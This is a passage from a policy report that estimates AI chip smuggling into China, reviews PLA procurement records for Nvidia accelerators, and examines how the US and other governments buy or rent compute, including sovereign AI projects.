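The figure for the Super Micro case is uncertain too. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold servers worth $2.5 billion to an intermediary and that most of the servers went on to China. But prosecutors gave a value only for deliveries to China in April and May 2025, which they said were worth $510 million. Epoch therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted. The evidence is better for some smaller cases. In the Hao Global plea deal, for example, the parties accepted that 1,776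 H100s had probably reached China.

Epoch published its list before the December charges and treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro intermediary as separate companies. If the Super Micro defendants were supplying Megaspeed, some chips may be counted in both totals.

To estimate total smuggling, the researchers then have to guess what share of it has been detected. They take 25% as the median, partly because researchers have found similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends more on this guess than on anything else in the calculation. If the known cases delivered 200,000 H100e, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%.

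Epoch's second method is based on sellers of restricted chips in China, dozens of whom reporters have interviewed. The researchers multiply the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year, then add an allowance for chips that bypass the sellers. For 2024 they assume 38 to 150 sellers. The volume per seller ranges from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, so the estimate is again very uncertain.

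The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the second 700,000. The researchers average random draws from the two, with more weight on the first, and get 660,000. Averaging narrows the range because a high draw from one method is often combined with a low draw from the other. But the methods rely on some of the same cases, so both may well be too high or both too low. The resulting range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore probably too narrow.

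The second method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In its October 2023 report *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. It expected larger operations later, and its simulations of a concerted smuggling effort gave anything from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

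Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggling grew faster than they had expected in 2023, when they gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have advertised the same chips. Still, the listings suggest that the trade had already far exceeded the 2023 estimate of a few thousand chips.

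### What trade and procurement records add

Customs data provide a check independent of journalists and prosecutors. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e at the value per H100e in Epoch's estimate for the Super Micro case, or about 90,000 if the declared values reflect black-market prices, which can be twice as high. Either amount, from one country alone, would be a large part of Epoch's median.

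The gap could have other causes. Two countries' figures for the same trade often differ, for example because one records where goods were made and the other records where they were sent next. But $3.2 billion is a large discrepancy, and it fits well with the other evidence about Malaysia.

C4ADS identified 50 individual shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to 2025 that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong or mainland China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million.

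C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* also covers Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In that period, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. The chips were usually a small part of a larger contract. One contract included four A100s for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute. Other buyers had links to the defence industry.

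These contracts are stronger evidence of a purchase than a news report, but they don't always prove smuggling, because a supplier could have imported an A100 legally before October 2022 and sold it years later. The shipments C4ADS found are also worth only $13.4 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips named in the documents. *Covert Compute* is therefore useful for showing who buys restricted chips, but not for estimating how many reach China.

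The table sets the estimates side by side. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

| Source | Period | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2023 | Hundreds of chips, possibly a few thousand | Judgement based on market reports |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | Number of sellers times volume |
| Zakaria | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) | CNAS estimate projected forward |
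| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Known cases scaled up, combined with seller counts |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | More than $3 billion, through Malaysia only | Gap between customs records |
| C4ADS | 2023–25 | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | Individual trade records |
| C4ADS | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips worth $1.7 million | Chinese procurement contracts |

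The three large estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. The customs data are the most independent evidence of large-scale smuggling.

### How Nvidia and governments have responded

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were being smuggled to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026) and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang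 acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and he promised to cooperate with investigators. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling and has appointed a chief compliance officer, but Huang argued that no company could stop smuggling alone.

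Senators asked him repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he did not give a number. McGuire calls the affair a massive compliance failure at Nvidia and says the company may have ignored warning signs. Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, has made senators more suspicious. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

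Huang's defence is plausible for chips that changed hands several times after Nvidia sold them. It is less convincing for Megaspeed, because Nvidia had certified the company as a cloud provider and inspected its sites. After Nvidia stopped selling to it, Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other suppliers.

Malaysia has required a permit to export US-designed AI chips since 2025, and says it is working with Singapore and the United States to stop smuggling. The smuggling investigations have already affected its data-centre industry. In *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), bankers said they had halted about half of all financing deals for planned projects.

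Malaysian customs officers have begun to seize shipments. In June 2026 they stopped 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit (S$16.7 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October the government announced it had intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). Singapore had earlier arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million.

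US investigators get little help in China, where selling these chips is legal. Chinese law also limits what foreign officials can investigate. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. With so few, it would have struggled to follow the trade even if Beijing had cooperated.

### Compared with legal and domestic supply

Judging by Epoch AI's proportions, China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. If smuggled chips are added to the total, they would make up about a fifth of it under the low estimate of smuggling, about a third under the median, and well over half under the high estimate.

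Epoch estimates that smugglers brought 169,000 chips into China in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, an increase of about two-thirds. The computing power of those chips tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents, because about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

Smuggling has contributed much less to China's capacity for inference. China legally imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 1.5 million chips. Together they had only about 220,000 H100e of computing power, a third of Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips. But they had at least 1.5 times the memory bandwidth of all the smuggled chips, even if every smuggled chip was a B200. Smuggled hardware is therefore most valuable for training, where the legal chips were weakest.

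There is no similarly detailed estimate for 2026. Investigations have disrupted several large operations. H200 server prices have risen in mainland China, which could reflect either less smuggling or growing demand.

Chinese companies may have got as much computing power from renting as from smuggling, if the rough figure of a million H100e is right. The US government can do far more about renting, because operators abroad depend on licences for new chips, while smuggled servers in China will keep running until they break down.

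## What computing hardware does the Chinese military try to buy?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, openly asks suppliers for Nvidia accelerators. Most of the publicly described requests are for a few chips or servers, and they name the A100, Nvidia's flagship of 2020, more often than any other model. PLA units want the hardware to run language models, carry out simulations and crack passwords, among other uses. Almost all the evidence comes from notices on Chinese procurement websites, which show what a unit wanted and sometimes who won the contract, but rarely whether any chips arrived.

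### Reading Chinese procurement notices

To buy something, a PLA unit can publish a request for proposal (RFP), which gives the specification and invites bids. It may later publish an award notice with the winner's name and the price. The PLA uses public notices partly to reach companies that have never worked for it. Some notices reveal a surprising amount about sensitive projects, but classified purchases do not appear in them.

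CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has published several studies of these documents. *Silicon Twist* (2022) draws on about 66,000 records from 2020 and analyses 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded. It identifies 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel or Microsemi. It found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Huawei or four other Chinese companies. Probably none of the 97 chips needed a US export licence at the time.

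The researchers doubted that Washington could stop this trade by listing military buyers. The PLA had many possible middlemen, and it often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that bought US chips themselves. They suggested restricting chips by technical features instead, and warned that a full embargo would damage the US chip industry. BIS introduced technical limits that October, so exporters could no longer get around the rules by selling to a civilian middleman. But middlemen in China can still resell older or smuggled chips.

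McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked more closely at the PLA's suppliers. They collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services from January 2023 to December 2024, using keywords and a language model to pick them out of a much larger set. "AI-related" here includes drones, virtual reality and data collection as well as language models and specialised chips.

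1,560 organisations won at least one of these contracts. The researchers examined the 338 that won two or more. Most of the top winners were state-owned defence groups and universities with long military ties, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, and the US government had sanctioned very few of them.

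The purchases were small, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 notices that listed a price. That would buy roughly ten H100s at the 2025 price. Together, these purchases came to $535.5 million, less than half the value of Tencent's $1.2 billion rental contract in Japan. The PLA was buying more over time, though, publishing 1,249 AI-related award notices from May to December 2024, about 20% more than in the same months of 2023.

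Award notices usually have less technical detail than the requests that precede them, so *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to help select and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese for the ones they analysed.

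Some of these requests seem to require a lot of computing power. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for computing and storage to model temperature and noise in the oceans, which helps in finding submarines. But budgets were usually modest and deadlines were often three to six months, so Probasco and her co-authors think many of the projects were trials or prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

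Their report mentions requests for Nvidia and AMD chips only briefly, because they left most semiconductor purchases for later work. It also omits references to individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check how the team chose or interpreted its examples.

### Sixteen H100s and other requests

In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gave the first details of the later work. It refers to hundreds of RFPs for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026 and describes a few of them. Most of the requests were for chips to install on the PLA's own premises, as one would expect, since the PLA has secrets to protect.

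In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory issued a notice asking for sixteen H100s. It wanted to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors with the help of two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, which have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Sixteen H100s are far more than the laboratory needed just to load these models. At 16 bits per parameter, the two models take up 204 gigabytes, which fits on three H100s. The laboratory may have wanted to serve many users, or to train the models further on its own data. By a common rule of thumb, training all of a model's parameters takes 16 bytes of memory for each one. The larger model would need 1,120 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280. The order therefore looks about right for a laboratory that planned to adapt an existing model. It would have cost around $400,000 at ordinary prices.

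Another RFP, issued two months later, was for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick think such a system could help with many tasks, including modelling weapons. By then, so many H20s had entered China legally that a supplier could have bought them without going to a smuggler.

In July 2024, a PLA unit sought to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick describe this as a military unit seeking controlled US hardware through an intermediary. That is true of the A100, but the V100 dates from 2017 and is slow enough to fall below BIS's technical limits, so the supplier could have met the requirement without any restricted chips. The amount of ordinary computing was also modest, equal to about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, which a dozen modern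 servers could supply.

### WireScreen's larger count

The largest published count of accelerators in Chinese military records comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on more than 20 million Chinese businesses. For its report *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them named specific accelerators. He also traced 374 companies involved in supplying the buyers and examined twenty purchases in detail.

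WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which announced Costello's study, gives figures for four Nvidia chips. The dates in the table show when BIS first restricted each chip's export to China based on its technical features.

| Nvidia chip | Records naming it, 2019–2025 | Restricted from |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | October 2023 |
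| H100 | 58 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | October 2023 |

Some of these requests were for chips that were not restricted at the time. WireScreen dates the 70 A800 records to the year or so when Nvidia could legally sell that chip in China, and some of the A100 records may date from before October 2022. The later requests, including those for H100s and H800s after October 2023, matter most for judging the controls.

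WireScreen's headline also overstates its evidence by describing the PLA as "acquiring" the chips. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the records do not establish whether restricted hardware ever reached the military. The Wire China shares a founder with WireScreen, so it had little reason to play down the findings.

The 540 records are hard to interpret even as a measure of demand, because a record may be for anything from a single workstation to a whole cluster. Costello found that some tenders failed for lack of suppliers, and a unit that tries again may publish a second notice for the same chips. WireScreen and CSET study the same kind of public notice, so their counts probably overlap.

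In January 2024, a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force asked for servers with A100-class GPUs that could run hashcat, a popular password-cracking program. Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023, together with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen suggests that this unit was building a range to practise attacks on Western networks. That is a reasonable guess, although the unit could also use the same equipment to practise defence.

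In late 2022 a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan ($354,000) that also required the winner to supply four Nvidia workstations. Anyone searching only for computer purchases would have missed this order, as well as many university purchases, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026).

The biggest contract in WireScreen's study, at 396 million yuan (about $55 million), is much larger than these. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which the United States put on its Entity List in 2015, awarded it to the distributor Digital China for a computing cluster of 474 nodes, or about $116,000 per node. Eight H100s alone would cost more than $200,000, so most of the nodes must have held fewer than eight accelerators, cheaper ones or none. The entire sum would have bought about 2,100 H100s, with nothing left for servers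 or networking.

Military units can also rent chips inside China. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force agreed to buy 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) of GPU time from Paratera, a commercial provider. At $2.50 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 130 H100s for a year. WireScreen points out that no chips cross a border in such deals, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access would not help much either, because Paratera's chips are already in China.

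Costello argues that export controls caused shortages and raised costs but did not cut the military off. His evidence for higher costs includes the elaborate arrangements among suppliers. Some suppliers were one-person companies that existed only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer, and others switched overnight from trading food to distributing GPUs. Companies would have little reason to do this if they could buy freely. The failed tenders suggest that some military units went without the hardware, at least for a time.

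Some suppliers had close links to Nvidia. Sitonholy, a company in Tianjin, was an "elite partner" of Nvidia in 2022 when it won a 780,000 yuan ($117,000) contract to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit. The US Commerce Department sanctioned the company in 2024 for acquiring US products for the PLA. Nvidia says it has not done business with Sitonholy for several years. CSET's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) describes an investigation by The Wire China, published in July 2026, into how other Nvidia partners supplied organisations linked to the military.

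### Purchases by blacklisted universities

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the defence industry, and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. That is about $65,000 per chip, more than twice the usual price outside China.

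The seller was a little-known company in the same province, and the buyer was the university's management school. The US normally refuses licences for sales to organisations on the Entity List, even sales of the H200, and this applies to the management school even though it is not an obvious place for weapons research.

The university's rentals look more significant. In January its school of cybersecurity awarded two seven-month contracts, each for about 441,000 yuan, to rent servers with eight H200s each. It wanted them for fine-tuning models and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If each contract covered one server running around the clock, the school paid about $1.60 per chip per hour. That price is normal or even low, which suggests that a blacklisted university could rent restricted chips without much of a premium.

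The university also rented servers with eight A100s and eight A800s. In April another of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing that required at least 24 A100s, to simulate structures and fluid flow. Engineers usually run such simulations with 64-bit numbers, which the A100 handles well and many chips built only for AI do not. The demand for Nvidia's products is therefore partly for general scientific computing.

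AsiaOne reports that Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found that several of the universities and institutes involved had close links to the defence industry or military research. The notices contained too little information for reporters to establish where the chips had come from. This evidence is still stronger than a request for proposals, because the university itself recorded buying the H200s from a named seller at a stated price.

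Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a less clear case. In June 2026, a national supercomputing centre that has been on the Entity List since 2021 awarded a contract for "one batch" of Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers, worth 148,500 yuan (about $22,000). The DGX Spark is on general sale in China. Nvidia makes special versions of the RTX 5090 for the Chinese market, but the award notice does not specify which version the centre ordered. Any supplier would still need a licence to sell US-controlled products to this buyer, but $22,000 buys only a handful of such machines, which would add almost nothing to a supercomputing centre's computing power.

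McFaul and colleagues found that the Seven Sons universities were among the most frequent winners of the PLA's AI contracts. A chip in a university laboratory can contribute to a military system even if no PLA unit ordered it. Counts of PLA requests and lists of chips delivered to PLA addresses leave out this indirect use.

### Does the PLA need American chips?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on US chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need Nvidia's products to build up its military. After WireScreen published its study, an Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "as silly as it is untrue" to suggest that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". The spokesperson said China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare".

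Nvidia is right that the known quantities are small, though they are larger than a few dozen. If each of WireScreen's 540 records represented one server with eight accelerators, and every order arrived, the total would be about 4,300 chips over seven years. That is about 1% of the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Huawei could have met this demand with two days of its 2025 production. Classified orders might make the total several times larger, but it would still be small.

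Huawei's total output for 2026 is about 1.5 million accelerators, and Chinese companies want more than that, so "millions to spare" is an exaggeration. But the PLA could get chips ahead of those companies if Beijing gave it priority.

Where Chinese chips are available, the military probably still asks for Nvidia's mainly because of software, since engineers would have to adapt their programs for Huawei's chips. The password-cracking program Hashcat, for example, needs a flexible processor and gains little from one designed to multiply large tables of numbers. Performance is another reason. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, judged in November 2026 that Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips still trail the best from Nvidia and AMD (AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026)).

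The commission says in its annual report that China is trying to evade export controls to get chips for "intelligentised warfare", the PLA's term for using AI in weapons, command and logistics. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, reports that the commission also believes the controls are keeping China's military behind. The procurement records support the first claim fairly well but the second much less, since nobody outside the PLA knows how well its AI systems work or what it would have built with unlimited chips.

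Huang's point about security has some merit. China's internet regulator has raised similar concerns about the H20, and a commander would be reckless to depend in wartime on hardware whose supplier answers to the enemy's government. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that many of the PLA's requests require domestic technology. In 2020, CSET's researchers had found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips, so the military has probably moved somewhat towards Chinese suppliers since then.

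However, a requirement for domestic equipment does not always exclude foreign chips. WireScreen found that military units often asked for Nvidia accelerators inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, two approved Chinese brands. On paper, these servers are Chinese products, so it is hard to measure the shift to domestic chips by counting the notices that demand Chinese products.

The security argument also applies much more to weapons in service than to research. A laboratory that uses H100s to model infrared images can keep them on an isolated network, and if the supply of new ones stops, its research slows but weapons in service still work. Most of the known requests come from laboratories, universities and cyber units, where the risk of using American chips is easiest to accept.

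Huang says that the PLA does not need US chips. McFaul and Bresnick of CSET have shown that parts of it want them, which is partly a different question. They concede that they can't measure how many the PLA uses, and a request for sixteen H100s would not prove that the PLA depends on US chips, even if the supplier delivered them. But their examples do contradict the stronger claim that the PLA avoids American chips because it doesn't trust them.

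House investigators questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, and he answered many questions by saying that he did not know or did not recall. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* reports that he did not repeat his earlier assurance that China was not using American chips to train its weapons.

### Models trained by commercial companies

The PLA can also benefit from US accelerators that it never acquires. The chip orders that CSET and Reuters describe are all far too small to train a leading model. Sixteen H100s would need about twenty years to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3. NUDT's cluster could do it in about two months if the whole $55 million went on H100s, which is impossible. The PLA depends on China's commercial developers for its best language models, and they have trained mostly on Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI found that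 developers had used Western chips for more than 90% of the 130 language models released in China from 2017 to 2024.

McFaul and Bresnick consider this a separate way for US compute to reach the Chinese military. They have seen requests for proposals for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, among others. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, write documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. A unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and other large models and had functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Other requests were for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and for a model to use in propaganda and "psychological attack".

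They argue that commercial companies, not the government, develop China's most capable models and that the PLA uses those models, so restrictions that slow the companies will also slow the PLA.

The first step is probably right, though McFaul and Bresnick say only that it is true to the best of their knowledge. The second is less certain. An RFP for a DeepSeek system is evidence of interest, but Probasco and colleagues warn that requests do not show whether a project worked or the PLA adopted the result. A unit could also have named DeepSeek because the model was fashionable in 2025, as companies did. Still, running a model that anyone can download is easy enough that at least some of these projects must have succeeded.

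The third step is the most doubtful. Many of the listed tasks, such as translation and document writing, do not need the latest model. In May 2025, a laboratory was content with 70-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models that were already well behind the best. A year's delay at DeepSeek or Alibaba would make little difference to this kind of work, but it could matter a great deal in cyber operations, where a slightly better model may find a weakness that others miss.

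Export controls also can't take back a model once a developer has published its parameters. The laboratory's "DeepSeek-70B" was probably a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 after further training Llama, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. If so, some of the computing behind a Chinese military project was done in Meta's data centres, and no chip had to leave the United States for it. McFaul and Bresnick mention a related problem, distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Chinese companies have reportedly done this with American models over the internet.

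The two ways of benefiting from US compute require different controls. A few thousand accelerators are enough for everything the PLA has publicly asked for, so export controls that let hundreds of thousands through will not stop it from getting them. Training new frontier models takes far more hardware, which is harder to hide or replace with Chinese chips. Limits on China's supply of accelerators are therefore more likely to affect the quality of the PLA's future models than its ability to run the ones it already has.

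## Do other governments buy accelerators or rent them?

US government agencies mostly pay companies for AI services instead of buying their own accelerators. The main exceptions are the national laboratories, which run some of the world's fastest supercomputers for science and nuclear weapons research. Many other governments are now paying for accelerators in their own countries, a policy known as sovereign AI. These projects depend heavily on US chips, and most are small compared with a hyperscaler's.

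### What US agencies pay for

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, made through 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and early 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that most of these were for services. Many included licences for software that a company runs and the agency uses on demand, so the agency doesn't handle the hardware. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they may not be typical of the whole government, but officials also told the auditors that they often bought AI this way.

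Officials gave practical reasons. AI systems need continual testing and updating, and some officials thought the quality of a company's service mattered more than the quality of its model. A senior official at the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned against committing to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves. An agency with a one-year licence can switch companies more easily than one that has bought its own servers.

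The larger deals follow the same pattern. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, though it may spend much less. The next month the General Services Administration announced deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that any agency can use.

Buying a service can still be expensive. The Army rejected an offer of AI targeting software for a new combat vehicle because the licence would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The same money would buy about 19,000 H100s a year, but the Army would still have needed the software.

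Contract records for the whole government support the same conclusion, but less clearly than they first appear to. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) identified 1,743 contracts signed between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions included "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts and could eventually spend up to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the potential value.

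Denford and his co-authors count 98% of the spending under two industry codes, one for professional and technical services and one for information, which would leave almost nothing for hardware. The 98% may describe a small part of the total, however, because the dollar amounts they list for the two codes come to only about $4.1 billion of potential value and many contracts have no code yet. Agencies can also file computers bought through a reseller under technical services, and a contract for "GPU servers" would not be counted unless its description mentioned AI. CSET's *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts* warns that finding all the relevant contracts in US procurement data is difficult, and Denford and his co-authors say they can't work out how much goes to data centres.

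### Supercomputers at the national laboratories

The Department of Energy's laboratories are the clearest case of a government that owns accelerators. In November 2026, their supercomputers El Capitan (Lawrence Livermore), Frontier (Oak Ridge) and Aurora (Argonne) were second, third and fourth in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

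The ranking measures the 64-bit arithmetic used in simulations, so it is a poor guide to AI compute. The Chinese machine in first place has no accelerators (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, and its organisers say new hardware is increasingly going into AI clusters.

The newest laboratory machine, Lux at Oak Ridge, is a public-private project. It has more than 4,000 of AMD's MI355X accelerators. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so Lux equals roughly 10,000 H100s, or a little over 1% of what CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. The laboratory's computing centre, OLCF, operates Lux for the Department of Energy and describes AMD as "co-investing" in it. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, citing Reuters, reports that the companies pay for the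 hardware and software while the laboratory houses the machines.

Half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The other half is for paying customers and AMD's own development and testing. The smallest contract is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 320 accelerators continuously. The US government is therefore renting out accelerators as well as using them.

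The Department of Energy plans much larger machines. Its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two systems for Argonne National Laboratory: Equinox, due in 2026 with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. In the meantime, Oracle is giving the department access to Nvidia chips in Oracle's data centres. If its chips are B200s, Solstice will have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s, close to what Oracle was running for OpenAI in Abilene in September 2025. But it is unclear who will own the chips, and Argonne lists Aurora and the smaller Polaris among the machines that now support the Genesis Mission, so Solstice's chips should not yet count as government compute.

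The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, has also announced two supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build around Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips (NNSA, 2026). A weapons laboratory has especially strong reasons to own its computers, because its data is secret and its simulations need 64-bit arithmetic year after year.

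### Classified military computing

The Defense Department's own computing is harder to measure. Unlike most agencies, it does not have to publish a list of its AI uses, and GAO's auditors chose their military cases from a classified list of more than 200 activities.

In May 2026 the department announced that eight companies could deploy AI on its classified networks. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A classified network is cut off from the public internet, so the models must run on accelerators inside it. The department could buy those accelerators, or a company could install its own and charge for their use. Neither GAO nor the contract data provides a count of these accelerators.

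Anthropic was not on the list. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the government use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which, according to Denford and his co-authors, effectively ended its work across the federal government. Even the world's richest military can lose a model it depends on over a disagreement with the supplier about how to use it. Owning the accelerators would not have prevented this, because the department would still have needed Anthropic's permission to run the model on them.

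### Counting sovereign AI projects

CNAS, the think tank that also estimated chip smuggling, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects. It includes a project if a government backs it with substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data and ties it explicitly to national strategic interests. A private data centre doesn't qualify merely by being in the country. The latest update, from August 2026, covers projects up to June.

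Governments started 41 sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). That is more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 in the second half of 2025. Of the new projects, 80% were for infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes that give researchers access to compute, up from 62% in the previous six months. The share across CNAS's whole index is 59%. The index now has about 185 projects in 67 countries, and 40% of those countries have only one.

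Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, or roughly 50 of them, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. A university cluster counts as much as a national one in this figure. Nvidia's true share is probably higher, because some entries, including one in Spain and one in South Africa, do not specify the chip.

CNAS's measure of foreign involvement has the same problem, because a project with no disclosed foreign partner can still use foreign chips. The South Korean model A.X K1, for example, lists only Korean partners but was built using Nvidia H200s. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, but this doesn't necessarily mean that countries are becoming more self-reliant.

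The investment figures need even more caution, because CNAS adds together early plans, signed contracts and money already spent. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed government spending. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, for example, has a listed budget of $3.54 billion and a little over 4,000 Blackwell chips. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $160 million, less than 5% of the budget. The $3.54 billion is probably the budget for the emirate's whole digital strategy.

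### Five projects compared

The table compares five projects from the index.

| Project | Who pays | Who owns and runs the hardware | Who can use it | Accelerators |
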